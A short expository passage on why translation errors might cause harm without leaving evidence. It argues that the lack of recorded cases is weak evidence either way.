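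Translation errors could cause harm and still leave little evidence of it. Readers who notice a wrong word usually correct it in their heads and carry on, and an investigator who works in one language may never see the original. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that the errors are harmless, though it doesn't support claims that they do harm.
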